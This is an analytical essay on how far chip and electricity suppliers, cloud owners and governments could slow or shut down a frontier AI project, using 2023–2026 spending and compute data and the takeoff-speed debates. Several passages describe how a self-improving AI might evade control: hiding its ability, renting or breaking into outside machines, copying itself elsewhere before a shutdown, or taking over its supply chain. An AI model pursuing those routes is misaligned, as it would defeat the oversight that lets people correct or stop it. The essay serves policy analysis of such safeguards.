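# Compute dependence and algorithmic leaps in frontier AI, 2023 to 2025, as evidence on physical leverage over a leading AI project

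## What physical leverage over an AI project means, and what each side expects

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their most capable AI systems by running huge numbers of calculations on specialized computer chips. A leading project needs thousands of these chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, and it gets most of this from others. Several of the companies say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses humans at every intellectual task, usually called superintelligence.

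Some researchers expect that a superintelligent system could escape its developers' control. Others worry more about a single company or government using one to dominate everyone else. In either case, people outside the AI project would want a way to stop it, and one obvious way is to deny it chips and electricity.

Researchers disagree about whether this would work. On the *continuous view*, AI ability grows steadily along with the wider economy, so a leading project stays dependent on outsiders for years. On the *sudden-takeover view*, one system could improve so fast on hardware it already has that cutting off its supplies would come too late to matter. Much of the dispute is about where advances in AI come from. Whoever controls the hardware controls the pace of progress if each advance needs more hardware than the last, but has much less leverage if better algorithms (the procedures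 by which a system learns and calculates) can do the same job on machines already in place. There is a good deal of evidence on this from 2023 to 2025, nearly all of it from language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

### Supply cuts and shutdowns

*Physical leverage* is the power of people outside an AI project to slow or stop it by withholding or switching off chips, electricity, buildings or other physical inputs. Chip manufacturers, electricity companies, owners of rented data centers, and governments that can give these firms orders each have some of this power.

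Outsiders can use physical leverage in two ways. A *supply cut* means refusing a project new chips, power or data-center space while letting it keep what it has. A *shutdown* means switching off or seizing hardware the project already uses.

A supply cut is easier to carry out than a shutdown, since a government can impose one at its own border without knowing what goes on inside the project. But it works slowly, and only against a project that needs to grow. A shutdown works even on a project that needs no new supplies, but the people attempting it have to know where the machines are, have the authority or force to reach them, and act before the system has copied itself to computers elsewhere. So if a project could keep advancing on a fixed stock of chips, supply cuts would lose most of their value, while a shutdown could still work for anyone who had enough warning.

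### What the chips are for

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that chips do. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication, and write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. Compute has three uses in AI development.

Researchers first have to find an improvement. They train a number of small models with and without each idea for a better algorithm, compare them, and throw most of the ideas away. The compute used for this is called *experimental compute*.

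The second is training a model with whatever survived. In *pre-training*, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a vast body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems. *Training compute* means the compute used in the final run that produces a model, excluding earlier experiments.

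The third job is running the finished model, which takes *inference compute*. With more of it, a developer can run more copies at once or let each copy reason for longer before it answers.

A project under a supply cut can still move chips from one job to another. When a training run ends, the same machines can run copies of the new model, and if the copies are good enough at AI research, they can look for the next improvement. The effect of a supply cut therefore depends on which job is short of chips. A project with a fixed stock of chips can keep finding improvements if researchers can test ideas reliably on small models, but if the benefits appear only in very large runs, the cut slows research as well as training.

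To compare algorithms with hardware, researchers use the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which an old method's compute would have to grow to match a new method's result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind practically all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. By that estimate, a project with 1,000 chips that switches to the transformer can reach a given test score as fast as it would with 7,200 chips running the older design. If outsiders had refused to sell it the other 6,200 chips, the switch would have cancelled the effect of their refusal, at least on that test.

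The figure doesn't count the experiments the inventors ran before they had a transformer. It may also vary with the size of the training run. A *scale-dependent gain* is one whose factor grows with the compute used, so a project with few chips gets less out of the same idea. If most algorithmic gains are like this, withholding hardware from a project also denies it part of the benefit of better algorithms.

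### The continuous view

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the classic version of this argument in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In them, "foom" means an AI's rapid climb from unimpressive to overwhelming. Hanson put the chance that a single system would make that climb suddenly and without warning at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

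Hanson's favorite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help a team build better tools, which would in turn help it build still better ones. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed, without displacing anybody. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his group's output was too slow to increase its capacity for further improvement. Both explanations fit the case, so the case alone does little to show which is right.

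Hanson's point about self-sufficiency is the part of his argument that bears most directly on leverage. In a 1999 essay that he reprinted during the debate, he complained that futurists keep imagining small groups that need nobody else. He argued that one group could take over the world through a technology only if progress in that technology depended solely on advances in the same field, the group could keep producing those advances at will, and the advances alone were enough for the takeover. He thought the modern economy was moving the other way, with innovation in each place depending on innovation everywhere else. He also pointed out that when firms need inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers share in its gains. For example, an AI company that has to buy more chips to keep its lead makes its chip supplier richer and more influential.

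Hanson also expected emulations of human brains to arrive before other kinds of AI. That guess now looks wrong, but his point about interdependence does not depend on it.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later became the main defender of gradual change. His essay "Takeoff speeds" appeared in 2018, and in 2021 he and Yudkowsky debated the question at length. Scott Alexander summarizes both in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano's central claim is that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even "gradual" change would be a faster economic transformation than any in history, though nobody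 could miss it. Christiano gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

His main reason is that people who can build something remarkable could usually have built a slightly worse but still worthwhile version a little earlier. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Before any system is great at this, a mediocre one will already have sped up research somewhat.

Yudkowsky made several arguments against this. He argued that regulators may keep useful systems off the market, so the economy would not reflect what exists in the laboratory. A capable system may also avoid attention by hiding its ability. And some inventions have no useful halfway stage, as with the nuclear bomb, which was not preceded by a slightly worse version. His longest-running example was the step from chimpanzees to humans. The number of neurons increased roughly fourfold, no more than it did from rhesus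 monkeys to chimpanzees, but this step came with language, science and control of the planet.

Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave a large and easy improvement unused for a long time. AI companies, he argued, constantly select for usefulness and would adopt such an improvement. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. That seems right for gaps people can see, which commercial pressure does close, but it is less clear that it closes gaps nobody has noticed.

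On the continuous view, governments would have time to use physical leverage, because they would see the change coming while the leading projects were still buying chips every quarter and selling products to pay for them. But Christiano's prediction is about economic output, and it doesn't establish that AI projects would remain dependent on suppliers. Even if the economy took four years to double, an AI project might be able to go two of those years without new chips.

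### The sudden-takeover view, with present methods

Yudkowsky's 2008 case began with feedback. He suggested that if researchers of fixed ability work on a problem, progress might follow a straight line, y = m·t. If the thing they improve also does the improving, its growth rate depends on its current level, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(m·t). Still stronger feedback makes growth faster than any exponential. Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would most likely either stall or grow explosively, and that steady growth in between would require an unlikely coincidence. He did not claim to be able to calculate the path.

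Hanson answered that anyone can predict an explosion by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out the rest. In real economies dozens of factors interact, many slow the others down, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. To produce an explosion, the feedback would have to be much stronger than all the drags on it. Chips are one of those drags, and much of the later evidence is about how large a drag they are.

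Yudkowsky expected hardware limits to be a small obstacle for a self-improving AI. He argued that computers had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make them think, so a midsize cluster, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. A self-improving system would therefore get close to the limits of its current hardware before it needed anything new. If it needed more, it could take over poorly defended machines on the internet or rent them. That would let it get around a cut in its hardware supply, unless someone was also monitoring the machines other people already had.

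Yudkowsky also had an answer to the longer-term problem of supplies. He said that someone in 1950 who received a modern computer could not take over the world with it, because the computing industry relies on a chain of chip factories. But someone who received a factory that could build copies of itself from raw materials perhaps could. He called this "swallowing" the supply chain. Such a factory remains hypothetical, and when Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually.

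An exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson shows the difference between refusing a project supplies and shutting it down. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard-of. Neither mentioned refusing it supplies, because the question by that stage was whether anyone would find out in time to shut the project down.

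The debate took place a decade before modern language models, but the current version of the argument centers on them. Steven Byrnes (2025) describes this version as an outsider in *Foom & Doom 1*. His example is *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and the world changes radically within months. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. Those who expect language models to bring about a sudden takeoff grant that the difficulty is high and rising steeply, but they think the effort will rise even more steeply because each new model supplies more and better artificial researchers. By Byrnes's account, getting from proto-general AI to superintelligence in *AI 2027* takes millions of person-years of research, most of it done by machines.

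*Software-only acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. If it can be sustained, a supply cut would arrive too late to matter. Whether it can depends on how quickly the AI systems doing the research run short of compute for their experiments.

### The sudden-takeover view, with a new kind of algorithm

Byrnes himself, who works on brain-like AI, expects a sudden takeoff for a different reason. He does not think language models will ever become superintelligent, however much computing power and engineering companies add. He expects someone to find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to what the human brain does, and he thinks it will need very little hardware. He guesses that something like one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, would be enough both to train a system with human ability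 from scratch and to run it at human speed.

Byrnes argues mainly from the brain. In his account, the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, repeated about a hundred million times. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this same design, unmodified, invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, though nobody has worked out how it operates. He adds that the relation between compute and performance already differs between algorithms, and concludes that the curves for language models are no evidence about the next kind of algorithm.

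The brain is evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but not that one graphics chip could run it. Byrnes offers little support for the one-chip figure in the essay. He refers readers to earlier work and says that the figure rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs.

He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research and between zero and two years of calendar time. He compares this to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from scratch. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a great deal of work, and getting it far beyond that took very little more. He guesses the new algorithm will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

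The natural objection, from Christiano's side, is that if an algorithm this powerful existed, somebody would already have found it, given how much money is being spent to find one. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after they first became possible, but he says it does happen, and offers wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction as examples. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved although it has carried a million-dollar prize for years. It may be unproved because it is hard, and a proof might still look simple afterwards. These examples show that the objection is not decisive, but they do little to make his own scenario likely, and his case still rests on the brain.

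In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter makes a stronger version of the objection. The commenter expects the new algorithm to be inefficient at first, needing perhaps a thousand times the compute of a brain. People with large clusters will get useful work out of that version first, and may combine it with language models. More than a year before a gaming GPU is enough, a much bigger cluster will therefore be running a system that automates large parts of AI research. Outsiders would then have some leverage over the first project to get there, even if they had none over later ones. Byrnes argues in the essay that a smooth path needs a bottleneck that allows impressive results, blocks superintelligence, and takes years to remove, and he cannot see what it would be. The commenter suggests that it could be the slow work of making the algorithm efficient. The disagreement remains unresolved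 because nobody has an algorithm of this sort to test.

If Byrnes is right, physical leverage in the usual sense is nearly useless. He expects that tens of thousands of people around the world will be able to train a superintelligence, and he thinks that knowing where all the giant data centers are would help only marginally.

### A proposal that restricts both chips and research

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the 2008 debate and employed Yudkowsky as a researcher. In November 2025 they proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their proposal is still useful here because it lists what people who fear a sudden takeover would want to control.

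Under the chip rules, governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would track new chips from the factory and locate existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which amount to a supply cut. The proposal also allows for stronger measures to disrupt a project that went ahead anyway.

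The table compares these limits with the training compute of three known models and with an estimate for Byrnes's new kind of AI. He guesses that it would train on a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022, and he takes GPT-4 as the reference point.

| Training run or limit | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, released 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
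| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, China, 2025) | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Proposed ban begins | 10²⁴ |
| Byrnes's new kind of AI | about 2 × 10²² |
| Proposed monitoring begins | 10²² |

The agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this ban but think it unavoidable, because progress comes from both compute and algorithms, and limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. If the agreement banned only research, companies could still scale up the methods they already have. If it capped only compute, the cap would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, could be trained under the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling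 in less than three years, and eventually on home computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. A single innovation on the scale of the transformer would bring nearly two years of that trend's progress at once, with little warning. A different kind of AI might also succeed with far less compute, and the agreement's proponents admit that it would not hold in that case.

Byrnes's scenario shows how little the chip rules could do in that last case. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which is below the limit of sixteen. If each chip manages roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, ten of them would complete 2 × 10²² FLOP in a little over three weeks. The rules would require approval for the run, but no inspector would be looking at the machines. The remaining control is the research ban, which the authors would extend to other kinds of AI only if those began to seem likely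 to lead to superintelligence. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Byrnes thinks regulating people who play with toy models and publish the results is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing.

The proposal also leaves most existing chips running, under inspection, so that people can keep using today's AI. The proposal acknowledges that a country that withdrew could therefore start training quickly, whereas if the world had dismantled its chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. This is the earlier distinction between a supply cut and a shutdown, applied to the whole world.

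### What each view predicts

Fast progress in algorithms is compatible with both views. A steady threefold reduction each year in the compute needed for a given result fits the continuous view. The two sides disagree about whether sustaining that progress requires growing amounts of hardware.

If the continuous view is right, a large advance should require a lot of compute at some stage. A model that took little compute to train should need a lot to run, or depend on compute-heavy experiments or someone else's earlier, larger model. The best algorithmic gains should depend on scale. Laboratories that cannot buy enough chips should fall behind, or keep up only by borrowing from those that can. AI systems should speed up AI research a little before they speed it up a lot.

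If the present-methods version of the sudden view is right, important improvements should come from small experiments and work about as well on a modest cluster as on a giant one. Laboratories short of chips should stay near the front through ingenuity. As AI systems take over more of the research, progress should speed up by more than hardware growth can explain. This last prediction is hard to check because the leading companies have kept adding chips, so nobody has seen how one would progress over several years with a fixed number.

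Byrnes's version predicts almost nothing about the same evidence. He does say that language models will never found and run a large company without human help, and if one did, that would cast serious doubt on his claim that superintelligence needs a different kind of algorithm. But an undiscovered algorithm that needs little compute could still exist. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models, to the extent it is real, comes from their particular reliance on data and compute and would not carry over to brain-like AI.

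So evidence from language models tests the first version of the sudden view but barely tests the second. That evidence, including measurements of how much compute a model took to build, also doesn't show whether a superintelligent system could replace its supply chain by taking over or building the power plants and chip factories it needs. Yudkowsky thought that one could, given the right manufacturing technology. Byrnes thinks that AI could do it after very little preparation, helped by the many chips that already exist.

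## The data-center build-out and who could withhold the machines

A few companies pay for much of the hardware that AI runs on. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $155 billion on capital goods such as buildings, servers and chips in 2023, and $416 billion in 2025. They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year.

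Published totals differ because some companies include finance leases in the figures they give investors and others leave them out, as *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* explains. It was published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI. Under a finance lease, a company gets its servers now and pays for them over their useful life, so a total without leases leaves out servers the company already has. Charles Fitzgerald, who has tallied this spending for ten years on his website Platformonomics, includes the leases. The table uses Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) for 2023 and 2024, its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* for 2025, and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* scoreboard (2026) for the companies' latest forecasts. The company figures for 2023 are calculated from the 2024 amounts and growth rates.

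| Capital spending, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast in October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 53 | 83.9 | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | about 32 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | about 28 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | about 41 | 75.6 | 118.0 | 170 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

These are totals for whole companies. In 2025 Amazon put $96.5 billion into its cloud business and most of the other $38 billion into warehouses, trucks and the like. Rising prices also account for some of the growth. According to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers' AI Spend* (2026), Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned 2026 spending to higher component prices, which add to spending without providing more chips.

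In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as groups of AI chips on one campus that can train large models. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold each year, about half from more chips (1.6 times as many each year) and half from better ones (1.6 times as fast). Each year, their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold and their electricity needs doubled.

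The sample covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at the same rate, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to a separate count in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The electricity trend may matter most for leverage. The leading systems' power needs doubled each year, even though the systems did about a third more calculation per watt each year, because companies made them so much bigger. If the trends hold, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. No existing industrial facility uses that much. Pilz and his co-authors expected power to become the tightest limit, and thought companies might respond by spreading one training run over several sites. Nobody could then stop the run by controlling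 a single power line.

### Colossus and Stargate

Colossus is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. By March 2025 it was the fastest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of. It held 200,000 Nvidia chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion and that the site needed about 300 megawatts, the amount of power used by 250,000 American households.

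xAI then built Colossus 2 in the same city. To compare sites with different chips, researchers convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two sites together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 300,000 of them. In May 2026 xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centers in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. That would be more than any of the four companies in the table expects to spend in 2026, and for now it's only a plan.

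In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 AI supercomputer and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX could presumably withdraw those machines.

Stargate, a joint project of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle, shows how far construction can lag behind an announcement. The announced total is $500 billion, more than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent in 2025. That December, S&P Global (2025) described the project as building a roughly one-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas. At Colossus's cost per megawatt, hardware for a gigawatt would cost about $23 billion, less than a twentieth of that total, though buildings and newer chips would add to the cost. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's entire capacity was 1.9 gigawatts, nearly all of it rented and spread over many sites.

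This gap matters to anyone who wants to restrain a project, because a supply cut can stop a data center only before it is built.

### Links in the chain

Lithography machines print the circuit patterns of AI chips onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Taiwanese company TSMC buys these machines and makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to an estimate by Epoch AI.

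The processor needs fast memory beside it. Three companies make this *high-bandwidth memory*: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the chips. In 2025 they took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processors. Most advanced processors went into phones, PCs and other products.

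Those shares indicate which links were short. Where AI companies already buy nearly all of the supply, they can get more only if a supplier builds new capacity, but where they buy an eighth, they can outbid phone makers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the tightest link in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory ran short after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. As of May 2026, all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

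Other signs of scarcity appeared in 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was short of compute in the near term. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year's capital spending by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity to it, as Fitzgerald reports.

However, a shortage does not restrain the leading projects the way a refusal to sell would. Suppliers sell scarce parts to whoever pays most, and the leading projects have the most money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity was growing faster than the world's total stock of AI chips in 2025, and forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The shortage has probably affected mostly smaller buyers.

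As Hanson would have expected, the suppliers have shared in the gains. If state-owned firms are left out, no company in Asia is now worth more than TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix. No AI developer comes near making its own advanced processors, memory and packaging. But these profits give suppliers a strong reason to keep selling, and they also have contracts to fulfill. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, including for equipment, capacity and energy. A supplier that decided on its own to stop delivering would probably be in breach of contract. A government is much more likely to cut off supply. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States each have jurisdiction over at least one company that the supply chain would struggle to do without.

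A cutoff early in the supply chain takes time to affect data centers. TSMC fabricates a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The buyer then has to install it, which took the cloud company CoreWeave around three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If a government stopped fabrication, finished chips would keep arriving for nearly four months. Stopping shipments of new lithography machines would take even longer to have an effect, since TSMC could keep using the ones it has.

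Electricity is at the other end of the chain. In early 2025 Platformonomics called power the scarcest resource of the build-out, citing long waits for permits and grid connections and Microsoft's role in restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island. Power companies, grid operators and state regulators control this link. Unlike chipmakers, which have little hold over a chip after selling it, they can affect machines that are already running, because a data center needs a constant supply of electricity.

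In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals, a real but mild case of withheld power. The pause cut off new supply but left connected machines alone, and it exempted sites that supply their own power. A company with enough money can therefore avoid the pause by generating electricity beside its data center. It would then depend on whoever sells the generators and fuel, so outsiders would keep some leverage even though the grid operator lost its own. The case shows that an authority can hold back new connections, but it is not evidence that one would take the far more drastic step of switching off a running AI project.

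### Owners and tenants

The companies that train the best-known models mostly don't own the machines they use. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024 and rented capacity in data centers that Microsoft owned. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic still owned very little of their hardware by September 2026 and rented the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use machines their parent companies own. SpaceX owns most of the machines xAI uses.

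According to Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.62 million. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are rough, because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips among AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

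In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these five, the best-supplied AI developers, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running. The September estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share is 51%, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

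Cloud companies have stronger leverage than chipmakers because they own the machines an AI developer is using and can shut them down. For instance, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents on a single Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. By the estimates above, that was around 40% of Anthropic's compute, and Amazon could have switched it off. In 2024, Microsoft could have switched off almost all of OpenAI's compute.

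This power has since become more dispersed. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in 2026, alongside Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. To stop OpenAI now, several suppliers would have to act at once, either on their own initiative or on a government's orders. The United States is well placed to give that order, since about 75% of the supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded was there, compared with 15% in China.

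Cloud companies have mixed motives, too. Amazon and Google earn a great deal from Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. A cloud company could cut off an AI developer for commercial reasons unrelated to safety, or refuse to act on a real danger because the developer pays well. This safeguard is even weaker for Google's and Meta's own AI projects, because the project and its cloud provider are parts of the same company. Outsiders who wanted to restrain either company would have to rely on governments or power suppliers.

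Leading developers used about half of the world's compute or less. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would draw on the rest if it rented machines or broke into them. Renting already works at scale. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of what it had been using at the end of 2025, without anyone making new chips for it. A supply cut that covered new chips but not rentals would not have prevented this.

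The amount of compute that leading AI companies can take over from other users may shrink. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Until then they can grow by taking a larger share, but afterwards they can grow only as fast as chip factories expand the total. The factories' owners would then have more leverage over them than anyone has today.

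### A supply cut in numbers

OpenAI has reported that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Suppose a project plans to triple its compute every year, but outsiders then refuse it anything new, including rented machines, while it keeps what it has.

If the project had C units of compute on the day of the cut, it planned to have C × 3^t after t years. It still has C, which is 3^(−t) of the plan. The table also gives the total number of calculations the project can do between the cut and each date, as a share of the planned total. This total is more relevant to a long training run, which adds up work over months.

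| Time since the cut | Compute, as a share of the plan | Total work since the cut, as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 94% | 97% |
| 1 month | 91% | 95% |
| 6 months | 58% | 75% |
| 1 year | 33% | 55% |
| 2 years | 11% | 27% |

The cut is severe for a project that depends on two more years of growth, but barely noticeable for one that needs only three more weeks. This remains largely true if the project had planned to grow faster. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more computation per watt. A project that had planned to grow at that rate would have 89% of its planned compute after a month, 50% after six months and 6% after two years.

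Several things could make the real effect smaller. If the cut began at the chip factories, and chips already in production kept arriving for 16 weeks, the project's compute would first grow by another 40%. Its machines would not wear out soon either, since Google writes off its servers over six years. The project could also move machines from serving customers to research. In 2025, OpenAI used around half of its compute for research and training and the other half to run models for users. Moving all of it to research would have doubled OpenAI's research compute at once, an increase that takes seven and a half months under a plan to triple compute every year. OpenAI would have lost its revenue, and around a billion users would have noticed, which would at least have warned outsiders that something was happening.

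Better algorithms could offset the cut as well. If the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite continued at a project with a fixed stock of chips, those chips could do nine times as much work after two years. The project would still be far behind its original plan, since better algorithms would also have multiplied the output of the chips it had planned to add, but it would be well ahead of where it started. The main uncertainty is whether the trend would continue without new hardware.

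By contrast, on its first day a shutdown removes all the compute it reaches, so it could still be effective against a process that takes weeks.

### What the spending is evidence of

On the continuous view, the spending is some of the strongest evidence available. Companies that compete fiercely and employ many of the world's best AI researchers still buy hardware on this scale, even though it strains their finances. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI, which adds Oracle to the group, finds that capital spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while cash from operations has grown only 23%. If that continues, the companies will need lenders and shareholders to fund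 further growth, and will depend on outsiders for money as well as chips. It's hard to see why they would accept this if their researchers could get the same results from the machines they already have.

Much of the spending, however, serves customers. Google's data centers run Search and YouTube. By outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements. Cloud companies build for thousands of clients. Even the leading AI developers use a large part of their compute to answer users' questions. If the other four split their compute as OpenAI did, developing new frontier models took up less than a quarter of the world's AI compute in 2025. That estimate is crude, but it means the $416 billion was not the price of one year's advance in AI ability.

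The objection weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's total compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, so even the half that went to research was several times all the compute it had at the end of 2023. Customers' payments also help pay for a project's next chips, so the project depends on the outside economy in that way too.

A more serious problem is that the spending fits the sudden-takeover view about equally well. A company that expected one decisive software advance would also want as many chips as possible when that advance came. Heavy buying shows that chips are useful, but not that progress would stop without new ones. A later supply cut also wouldn't remove the chips a company had already bought.

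AI developers already have a large stock of chips. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs of the time, not counting the experiments beforehand. On median estimates, at least three developers each had a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough to do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

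Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, describes what a company might do with such a stock after a software advance. He projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its compute. Taken literally, that is roughly a million person-years of thought every week. A supply cut would be close to useless against research at that speed, because the project would still have 94% of its planned compute after three weeks, according to the table above.

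The 6% figure depends on guesses that superintelligent AI will exist by then, that algorithms will have become much more efficient, and that the company will have chips designed for running models. Dean separates this part of the forecast, which relies on the *AI 2027* scenario, from his projections of chip production, which he calls uncertain but informed. Those projections have held up fairly well so far. He expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimate of chips sold is about 20 million.

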